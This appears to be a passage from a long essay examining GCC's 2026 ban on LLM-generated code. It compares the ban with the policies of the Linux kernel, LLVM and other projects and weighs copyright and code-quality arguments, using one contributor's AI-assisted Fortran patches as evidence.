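By October he had changed his mind. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives the figures that persuaded many maintainers. Linux 7.3 had received a record 18,533 changes by its seventh test release, and only 1,884 of them, about 10%, carried the tag. At the Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October, the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that about 90% of contributors now use LLMs. Some had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Corbet said the project should either enforce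 the requirement or drop it, and the maintainers agreed to drop it.

Levin posted a patch the next day to remove the requirement from the documentation. Some outlets treated the change as settled, including Slashdot, which announced in its headline that maintainers could "now" submit AI code without declaring it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) was more careful, reporting on 16 October that several prominent maintainers supported the patch but nobody had merged it yet. No later report of a merge seems to have appeared.

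Some disclosure would remain if the patch were merged. Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, had noted in the July thread that a separate document on generated content also calls for contributors to disclose their tools, and Linuxiac reported that this document would stay. Attendees at the summit also suggested that contributors describe how they made a patch in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches on the mailing list. Reviewers would still see the information, but it would no longer be in each commit's message, so it would be much harder to later find every change made with an LLM's help.

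The kernel's experience suggests that GCC's ban will be hard to enforce, because GCC also depends on contributors to say when they have used an LLM. Many kernel developers did not disclose their LLM use even though the kernel would have accepted their code. A GCC contributor who discloses that an LLM wrote a 60-line fix can expect a refusal, and so has more reason to hide it. Albert admitted to hiding his use of AI for fear of rejection before GCC had any policy.

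According to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), Pinchart replied to this kind of argument by accepting that some developers would cheat, but he thought the community should still state what it expects. The same is true of the DCO, which GCC can't check either. If most contributors are honest, a ban will keep out a lot of LLM code even though some gets through. GCC has more reason to worry if the kernel's 10% is typical of how people behave when a rule embarrasses them.

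### Torvalds on restricting tools

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, answered Pinchart angrily on 13 October. He wrote that he didn't understand the "idiotic concept" of telling people not to use AI for particular purposes. He sarcastically suggested that Pinchart give up compilers and write his patches in assembler to prove he understood what the computer was doing, and write his commit messages without a text editor. According to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), he called such rules "UTTERLY STUPID" and said he simply expected people to understand what they were doing.

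This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks that using an LLM proves a developer is incompetent. It would work better against Zig's rules than against GCC's, which restrict what people submit more than which tools they use. It also doesn't address the infringement problem. A compiler translates source code the programmer supplied, so its output normally contains nothing of unknown origin.

GCC adds small pieces of its own copyrighted runtime library to the programs it compiles. GCC's developers added an exception to the license so that people can distribute those programs on their own terms. They could do this because they knew whose code it was. The company behind an LLM can't give the same permission for code written by millions of other programmers. One reader commenting on OpenNET's report asked whether anyone can publish generated code under the GPL, but the reports of Torvalds's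 message don't include an answer.

Torvalds had his own LLM-assisted patches under review that week. He had used Anthropic's Claude Code to work on an old problem that slows Linux when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot, the assistant wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he measured a 23-fold improvement in an artificial benchmark. Reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen in a certain order, and Torvalds handed the work to another developer who knew the problem.

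People write race conditions too, and several developers had tried over the years to fix this problem without complete success. One case is weak evidence of how good AI code usually is. Review did work here as it is supposed to under the kernel's rules, although a patch from Torvalds probably gets more attention than most.

### Bugs that arrive faster than fixes

The kernel now gets so much AI-assisted work that Torvalds has grown tired of mentioning it. Linux 7.4 had the largest first test release ever. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Torvalds thought AI might not be the only cause, since developers may also expect 7.4 to get long-term support. But when he announced the second test release on 8 November in *Linux 7.4-rc2* (Torvalds, 2026), he wrote that AI-driven fixes accounted for much of it and that people could take this for granted from now on.

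He also passed on word from the developers of BPF, a system for running small programs safely inside the kernel, that they were now fixing bugs faster than new reports came in. Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel hadn't reached that point.

This suggests that GCC's policy could create extra work for its developers. GCC lets people use LLMs to find bugs, but a person has to write any fix that is long enough to be legally significant. The kernel's rules require an AI assistant that finds a bug to write the fix too, and describe this step as "not optional". If LLM users start sending GCC reports at anything like the kernel's rate, GCC's developers will have to write many of the longer fixes by hand, even when the person reporting the bug already has a working one. GCC could still accept the many fixes that are only a few lines long, at least until one contributor's small fixes add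 up to a legally significant amount.

### LLVM, the other compiler

LLVM is a closer comparison than the kernel because its developers do the same kind of work as GCC's and face the same kinds of bugs. In late 2025 one of them proposed a policy with the slogan "start small, no slop". The draft, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* (2025), calls LLVM's approach "fundamentally liberal". It lets contributors use whatever tools they like but requires them to review, test and understand everything they submit, and it encourages them to disclose substantial AI use.

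Most of the draft is about reviewers' time. It uses the term "extractive", from a book by Nadia Eghbal, for contributions that take more effort to review and merge than they are worth. A maintainer who receives one can paste in a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it, then stop engaging. Under the draft, new contributors should also keep their first patches under 150 added lines, excluding tests, until they have built up expertise and trust. Its author admitted that the number was "completely arbitrary" and came from looking at the size of recent changes.

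That limit is an example of what compiler developers may write when they want to save reviewers' time. It is a guideline, about ten times GCC's threshold, and it applies to newcomers only until maintainers trust them. One LLVM developer who broadly supported the draft still didn't want to start counting how many lines people had contributed. Maintainers who follow GNU's manual have to do that counting, and GCC's limit applies equally to a newcomer and to someone with 20 years of commits. These differences make it less likely that GCC chose its threshold mainly to reduce review burden. But LLVM's draft exempts tests, as GCC's policy does, so that exemption can make sense for reasons other than copyright.

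The short copyright section in LLVM's draft says that AI raises many questions "that have yet to be answered". It makes contributors responsible for having the right to submit their code. Using an AI tool to regenerate copyrighted material doesn't remove the copyright, it says, and LLVM will take out any contribution that breaks the rule. Infringement is as serious a problem for LLVM as for GCC, since a copyright owner could complain about finding their code in either compiler. LLVM's draft relies on contributors to prevent infringement and on removing any infringing code later, while GCC tries to keep such code out.

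The ownership problem is much less serious for LLVM. Its license lets companies build closed-source compilers from its code, and many do, so LLVM loses little if nobody owns a particular function.

At least one LLVM developer wanted a complete ban, for reasons that sound a lot like Wakely's. The developer argued that neither the author nor the reviewer of a patch can tell whether an LLM's output has licensing problems. He or she accepted that the same could be true of code written by people, but said that the project had decades of experience with people and could reasonably trust them to think about where a contribution comes from. The developer also complained that AI was using up scarce reviewing time. A compiler developer can evidently hold both the copyright view and the quality view, and could have voted for GCC's policy on either ground.

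The LLVM project did not follow that advice, and introduced its more permissive rules in early 2026.

Fedora, a Linux distribution, has also approved rules for using AI tools, and LLVM's draft borrowed some of its text from Fedora's proposal. One LLVM developer criticized Fedora's opening statement that AI is a "transformative technology" as an unnecessary value judgment, and another objected that the wording encouraged machine-generated contributions when a project should at most tolerate them. Fedora mainly packages software that other projects write, so its rules are weaker evidence of what a compiler project can safely accept.

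### Projects that refuse

The Java project OpenJDK is as important to many companies as GCC, and it also refuses LLM-generated contributions, a policy Andrea Pinski had cited in April. OpenJDK has concerns about safety and security, and about the rights that contributors must grant Oracle. Oracle also sells Java commercially, so it has its own reasons to want clear ownership. OpenJDK's refusal therefore gives some support to both explanations of GCC's ban.

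On 11 November 2026, the website Open Source Says No listed 22 projects that ban AI-generated contributions. They include the emulator QEMU, the browser engine Servo and the programming language Zig, but also a C++ programming course and a small PHP library. Another listed project, a collection of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude, stopped taking AI-assisted submissions because it was getting too many.

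The number 22 is an unreliable measure of how common bans are. Visitors suggest projects by pasting in a GitHub link, and an automated check looks at the policy, so the site can easily miss projects that develop their code elsewhere, as GCC does. It also puts quite different rules under one label. Immich asks people not to send LLM-generated code, while the pdfcpu project, which makes a PDF tool, refuses only work that AI has "created substantially". The site doesn't list how many projects it has checked without finding a ban. The fixed sample that Hora and Robbes used is a better guide.

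The wording of the bans is more informative than how many there are. The game engine Fyrox calls itself "handcrafted" and rejects "AI-generated slop", an objection mostly about quality and taste. The game Veloren presumes that LLM output is "tainted", a word developers often use for code of doubtful legal origin.

QEMU's rule is very close to GCC's. QEMU declines contributions believed to "include or derive from" AI-generated content. The rule appears in its guide to code provenance, meaning where code comes from and who has the right to submit it. GCC's working group mentioned QEMU's existing policy in April and may well have taken the idea of declining anything "derived from" LLM output from it. If so, the idea came from a document about the right to submit code, which slightly favors the copyright explanation.

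### Libreboot gives up its ban

Libreboot found it difficult to refuse AI code while depending on projects that accept it. The project develops free boot firmware, the software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. In October it banned all use of AI in preparing changes. OpenNET's *Проект Libreboot отменил полный запрет на код, созданный при помощи AI* (2026) reported on 21 November that Libreboot had dropped the total ban after about a month.

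Libreboot's developers still oppose AI, but they rely on Linux and on two firmware projects, coreboot and EDK2, all of which accept AI-generated changes. To keep such code out, Libreboot would have had to maintain its own versions of coreboot and EDK2, and it didn't have enough people to do that. In July, according to a Slashdot headline, Torvalds had told critics of AI in the kernel to "Fork it. Or just walk away", but Libreboot could not do either.

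The project now accepts AI-assisted code from trusted professionals who understand every line and take responsibility for it. It also considers AI justified for analyzing proprietary firmware if a knowledgeable developer controls the work and it speeds up a free replacement. The developers decided that free code written with AI is better than having only proprietary code, and that the freedom code gives users matters more than where it came from. They still complain that most AI-generated patches are poor and that checking them exhausts maintainers.

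GCC is in a much stronger position than Libreboot to refuse AI code. Most of its code is its own, and it imports relatively little from projects such as LLVM. Its policy already exempts those imports, so GCC never promised a source tree free of LLM code and doesn't have to fork anything to comply. GCC also has less to gain from accepting AI code. If Libreboot refuses an AI-assisted port to a laptop, the laptop's owner may have no free firmware, whereas a GCC user whose bug goes unfixed still has a free compiler.

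The futility argument does have some force against GCC, though, because GCC can protect only its own part of a system. A Linux distribution that ships GCC also ships the kernel and often LLVM. If LLM code in either turns out to infringe a copyright, the distribution will have a problem even if GCC's developers wrote every line of GCC by hand.

### How much legal risk others accept

The kernel's acceptance of LLM code doesn't make the code lawful. A court wouldn't excuse a copied function in GCC because the kernel contained one too. But the kernel's example is some evidence of how large the risk looks to people with a lot at stake, since big companies employ many kernel developers and have lawyers who could have objected. The evidence is weaker because some of these companies sell AI models or the chips that run them. Levin, for example, works at Nvidia. Wakely had dismissed GitHub's study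 of copying for a similar reason.

The wide use of AI code may also give GCC some protection. If courts decided that ordinary LLM output often infringes, the decision would affect so much software that companies and governments would have a strong interest in finding a solution, perhaps through licensing or new laws, and GCC would benefit too. But if a single copyright owner found one copied function in GCC, nobody else would need to help.

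The GPL works only if somebody owns the code, and both GCC and the kernel are under the GPL, so the ownership problem applies to both. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) argues that the kernel project is therefore making a serious mistake. It claims that, because the US Copyright Office wants applicants to identify AI-generated material, hiding which parts came from an LLM will make it impossible to claim copyright in the kernel in the United States, and that companies will then be able to make closed versions of it.

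This is overstated, because unlabeled patches from 2026 don't cancel the copyrights in decades of older code. The warning is more plausible for new parts of the kernel, such as a driver that someone added in 2026 without recording how they wrote it.

GCC differs from the kernel mainly in who would go to court to enforce the license. Kernel contributors or their employers keep the copyrights, so no single organization can enforce the license for most of the code. The FSF is GCC's main copyright holder and can act for the whole project, so it has more reason to want clear records. This difference has shrunk since 2021, when GCC started to accept code without an assignment. It also matters less because of LLVM, since a company that wants to build a closed compiler can already start there and has little need for a few unowned pieces of GCC. Still, the GNU Project exists to produce free software,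 so it may value copyleft more than Torvalds does and could reasonably accept less risk to it.

GCC's developers knew about the kernel's policy when they decided to be stricter. Their April draft treated signatures and tags similarly but refused generated code, and the reasons given for that difference were all legal.

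## Whether AI-written code is worse and whether reviewers can tell

GCC's developers could judge AI code from their own experience, not only from other projects' complaints. Before they adopted the ban, they had merged more than two dozen patches that Christopher Albert made using AI tools.

### Albert's record

Albert wrote in April that he had used AI tools in much of his recent work on GCC, and that in at least some of the patches they had done more than suggest ideas. He hadn't said so publicly because he feared rejection, but he had been more open in private out of respect for the reviewers who were giving their time.

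He then posted a list of his commits to GCC's main branch. According to Digestware's machine-written summary, he said that all of them were made with some help from LLMs. The link was broken, so he made the whole repository public for anyone interested in how he worked (Digestware quotes his message). "Some help" could mean anything from a hint to a complete function, and it is unclear from the summaries how much of the code an LLM wrote.

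Albert worked mainly on GCC's Fortran front end, the part that translates Fortran programs into a form the rest of the compiler can use. The front end's change log has 26 entries with his name between 14 February and 13 April 2026, more than any other developer has, though three are shared (GCC, 2026). Several concern OpenMP, a system for writing parallel programs. Another change stopped GCC from giving certain warnings about an outer loop when its inner loop might never run. Some of the bugs had been open for years, judging by their report numbers.

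By 15 November nobody had reverted any of these changes. The Fortran developers do revert patches when they have to. In January Jerry DeLisle reverted one of his own, and in February Harald Anlauf reverted another contributor's, which was reapplied two days later.

But avoiding a revert is a low standard. Developers often keep a flawed patch and fix it later, so these fixes are more informative than reverts.

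### What needed fixing afterwards

One of Albert's larger patches, from November 2025, changed how GCC copies Fortran data types that contain arrays of their own type, such as a tree whose branches hold smaller branches. Copying such a tree properly means copying every level. GCC used to write out the copying code level by level while compiling, and it never finished because the type contained itself. The patch, described in a commit message from GCC (2025), made the compiler generate a helper function that copies the elements while the program runs. It added about 140 lines to the Fortran runtime library and its build files alone, so GCC's policy would now exclude it if an LLM wrote any of it.

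The next day GCC needed a second patch. The new code kept a record of the types it had already encountered, but it reused that record when it shouldn't have. As a result, a type that contained several such arrays sent the compiler into endless recursion again, nearly the same failure the first patch was supposed to fix. Albert also signed the correction, which included a new test. Two days after that, Mark Wielaard regenerated two build files because someone had produced them with the wrong version of a tool.

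More flaws turned up over the winter. The November work had added a condition that made GCC allocate memory twice for some nested arrays, and DeLisle removed it in January. In February Albert changed how GCC registers the helper function, so that the compiler's own memory cleanup would not run when it could discard data still in use.

Someone who distrusts AI code could reasonably cite this patch. It had a sensible design, a clear explanation and tests, but it still contained at least three mistakes, one of which took about twelve weeks to fix. Richard Biener was worried about patches like this, although this part of GCC had developers who knew it well enough to find the problems.

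But the Fortran developers evidently thought the design was worth keeping. In August, after the ban, Paul Thomas extended the same mechanism to single values as well as arrays.

The 26 entries from 2026 show a milder version of the same pattern. At least four of them corrected Albert's own earlier work. On 12 March, for example, he made GCC clean up after a declaration it had rejected, and three days later he changed the cleanup so that it wouldn't free data that other parts of the type still needed. Other developers had to return to at least two of his fixes. In July, Jakub Jelinek corrected the one about loop warnings, which hadn't allowed for loops with non-integer counters, and in August Anlauf fixed a memory leak in the same function. In another case, Albert made GCC return an empty result when it met an unexpected expression, and added an error message two days later. DeLisle returned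 to that bug in July and changed how GCC handles such expressions at an earlier stage, which suggests that Albert may not have fixed the underlying problem.

The log doesn't provide a fair way to judge whether that is a lot of repairs, because it doesn't reliably show who else used AI. But repairs are ordinary in this part of GCC. In June Thomas Koenig, who had argued in April that LLM-generated patches need special care, added warnings about variables that a program sets but never uses, or uses but never sets. The log lists no AI tool for that work. It needed at least seven follow-up changes within six weeks, including a colleague's fix for a missing null-pointer check. A bad warning usually does less harm than allocating memory twice, so the problems in Koenig's work may have been less serious than some of those in Albert's. Still, a project that expected large changes to be right the first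 time would have to turn away its regular developers too.

The log also doesn't list patches that reviewers rejected, so nobody can work out Albert's acceptance rate from it, and it doesn't record how long the reviews took. Both omissions matter a great deal for the quality explanation. Albert thanked reviewers for engaging seriously with his patches, and Jerry D described several people testing them behind the scenes and discussing them by email and in a chat channel. Reviewing three merged fixes a week from one contributor is a lot of work for a small group. The good results may have owed as much to the reviewers as to Albert or his tools.

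### Whether reviewers can tell

Albert's patches are an imperfect test of whether reviewers can recognize AI code, because he had told some of them that he used AI. Others, such as Andrea Pinski, clearly hadn't known.

Readers of LWN argued about detection in the comments on its article about GCC's policy. According to a summary of the thread on lechynte.srht.site, the maintainer of the Linux manual pages finds AI use easy to spot in substantial patches from people who don't contribute regularly. The maintainer says that AI too often makes a basic mistake two lines away from where it did the same thing perfectly, and that almost always at least one line "screams 'AI'". This inconsistency is a plausible sign, because a person who knows how to do something correctly will usually do it correctly again.

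When the maintainer challenged contributors he suspected of using AI, they admitted it. Some then rewrote their patches by hand, and others left.

A developer of systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, took the opposite view. The developer argued that with models at the level of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, a competent programmer's AI-assisted work is "simply indistinguishable" from other work. Systemd had required contributors to mark AI help with a "Co-developed-by" line, but dropped the requirement because it had become pointless. The developer now judges pull requests only by whether they are good or bad. The Linux kernel's maintainers agreed to drop their own tag in October, but mainly because few people used it.

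The two accounts could both be right, because one is about occasional contributors and the other is about competent programmers.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since that exchange, and the manual-page maintainer's method may not work as well on code from those models. If they make fewer careless mistakes, maintainers will have fewer clues. The code may also be better on average, but the remaining mistakes will probably be harder to find because there won't be an obvious one nearby.

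### The good code nobody counts

Lechynte points out a bias in the claim that maintainers can always recognize AI-written code. If a skilled programmer submits good code written with an LLM, nobody finds out, so maintainers who are confident they can spot AI code have learned what it looks like only from bad examples.

The confessions on the manual-pages project are good evidence that its maintainer rarely accuses people wrongly, but they don't show how much AI code he has accepted without noticing. Suppose 100 people each send an AI-assisted patch to a project, and 30 of the patches contain an obvious sign of AI use. If the maintainer challenges those 30 people and they all confess, he has been right every time but has unknowingly missed the other 70 patches.

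The systemd developer's claim that AI-assisted patches look like any others is similarly hard to check. A reviewer has to know which patches are AI-assisted, and people who disclose this may be more careful than people who don't. A patch can also look fine during review and still be worse. The memory leak in Albert's loop-warning fix lasted four months, and nobody who read the patch in April seems to have caught it.

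Albert's list partly avoids this problem because he disclosed a whole series of patches at once, after GCC had merged them, so the ones that worked are as easy to find as the ones that needed repairs. But the list covers only merged patches by one skilled contributor to one part of the compiler.

To learn whether AI code is worse on average, researchers would need to give developers similar bugs, choose at random who may use an LLM, and hide from reviewers which group each patch came from. They would have to count the reviewers' hours as well as the defects, and follow the merged code for months, because flaws like the double allocation don't appear right away. The models would probably be out of date before the results were ready. A project that has to decide now whether to accept AI code can't expect a precise answer, and the answer for a popular web framework might not hold for a compiler.

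### Who answers the bug reports

Willy Tarreau, who develops HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, was more worried about what happens after a patch is merged. In the LWN discussion, he asked who will respond when someone reports a bug in the code three years later. He described AI-generated submissions from people who use random account names and disposable email addresses, report something, and then disappear.

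This concern applies even to code that is good when it is submitted. A function can break when something around it changes, and somebody then has to understand it. If the contributor has left, the maintainers have to do it.

Albert signed the correction to his November patch the day after the original, and repaired several later fixes within days. The log has no entries from him between mid-April and August, then three between 8 and 16 August, shortly after GCC announced the ban. He may have been waiting for the policy, or just busy. During that gap, Jelinek and DeLisle dealt with problems in his earlier fixes, so even a conscientious contributor left some work for others.

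Tarreau also thought that reviewing an AI-produced fix can take almost as long as writing one, because the reviewer has to understand it fully before taking responsibility for it. He still saw some benefit, since AI can help group related problems and reduce switching between topics. AI may help GCC a little more than his remark suggests, because several of Albert's bugs had gone unfixed for years, and a patch that fixes one of them is useful even if it saves the reviewer no time.

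A project that shared Tarreau's worry would probably consider whether a contributor is likely to stay, but GCC's ban doesn't take this into account. It excludes a long patch written with an LLM even if the developer has answered every bug report for ten years, and it allows one that a stranger wrote by hand and will never look at again.

### Rules that depend on honesty

If reviewers can't reliably recognize good AI code, GCC has to rely on contributors to disclose it. One participant in the LWN discussion, quotemstr, thought this would backfire: "Unenforceable rules that punish honesty breed dishonesty." Another, dskoll, replied that people who break rules on purpose tend to slip up eventually. They have to answer questions about code they didn't write and keep their story consistent for years, which is difficult in a community where reputation matters.

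Albert's experience supports quotemstr more than dskoll. He had feared rejection, and Pinski called for it once he disclosed his use of AI. He told people himself, apparently without having slipped up, during a discussion in which keeping quiet would have been easier. He also promised to add an "Assisted-by:" tag from then on. However, GCC had no rule on AI use at the time. Someone willing to keep quiet about a tool that the project hasn't banned may be less willing to break an explicit rule, particularly when signing a legal declaration under their own name.

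Dskoll's argument is also stronger when applied to contributors who don't understand their patches. A reviewer can ask why a function frees its memory in one place and not another, and a contributor who only pasted the code will struggle to answer. A competent programmer who has studied an LLM's patch can answer nearly as well as if they had written it. So GCC is least likely to catch the contributors whose code gives it the least reason to worry about quality.

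Some contributors will obey the ban. One programmer started adding direct support for Linux system calls to GCC years ago but lost the work when a laptop fell. They rebuilt the patches with AI help and took them further, but said after the ban that they would no longer submit them. Another commenter questioned whether GCC needed the feature at all. Lechynte argues that the policy mostly affects honest people like this programmer, because maintainers would reject obvious slop without it. That overlooks the reviewing time a clear rule can save.

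GCC's log also shows that Paul Thomas openly credited AI even after the ban, which is puzzling. In June, before the ban, two of his entries listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 alongside him. At least one of these was a tiny fix that made the compiler copy one more attribute when it copies a set of them. On 20 October, almost three months after the ban, another of his entries included the words "assisted by Claude Haiku". That change affected four files and added at least two functions, so it was almost certainly longer than 15 lines.

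The log doesn't show what Claude did. If it only helped with research or debugging, the policy allowed the patch, and Thomas disclosed more than he had to. If Claude wrote some of the code, the policy, read literally, would have excluded the whole change. Nobody had reverted it by 15 November. Either way, an experienced developer felt able to credit an AI model, so the ban hasn't stopped all public mention of AI.

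### What better code would change

A ban based on quality has to assume that AI involvement is a good enough sign of a bad patch. Albert's record makes that doubtful for skilled contributors whose work gets careful review. GCC could still defend a general ban as a way to save reviewers' time, but that defense would not be very strong for contributors like Albert, and it would get weaker overall as the models improved.

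Copyright is a separate problem from code quality because a correct function can still be copied. Even if Albert's fix for the loop warnings had been flawless, Albert couldn't have answered Jonathan Wakely's question about where the code came from. Jelinek and Anlauf's repairs made the code work better but didn't change who owned the rest of it. Reviewers' inability to tell AI code from human code doesn't remove the copyright risk, because the owner of a copied function can complain whether or not anyone at GCC noticed that an LLM had supplied it.

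If the legal risk were pressing, though, GCC would also have reason to worry about code it merged before July, since an earlier merge doesn't make a copied function lawful. The policy covers only new contributions, and the Fortran log shows no effort to remove Albert's earlier work, even though he has identified it. GCC's developers may consider the risk too small to justify removing fixes that people use, and Thomas's extension has depended on the November patch since August.
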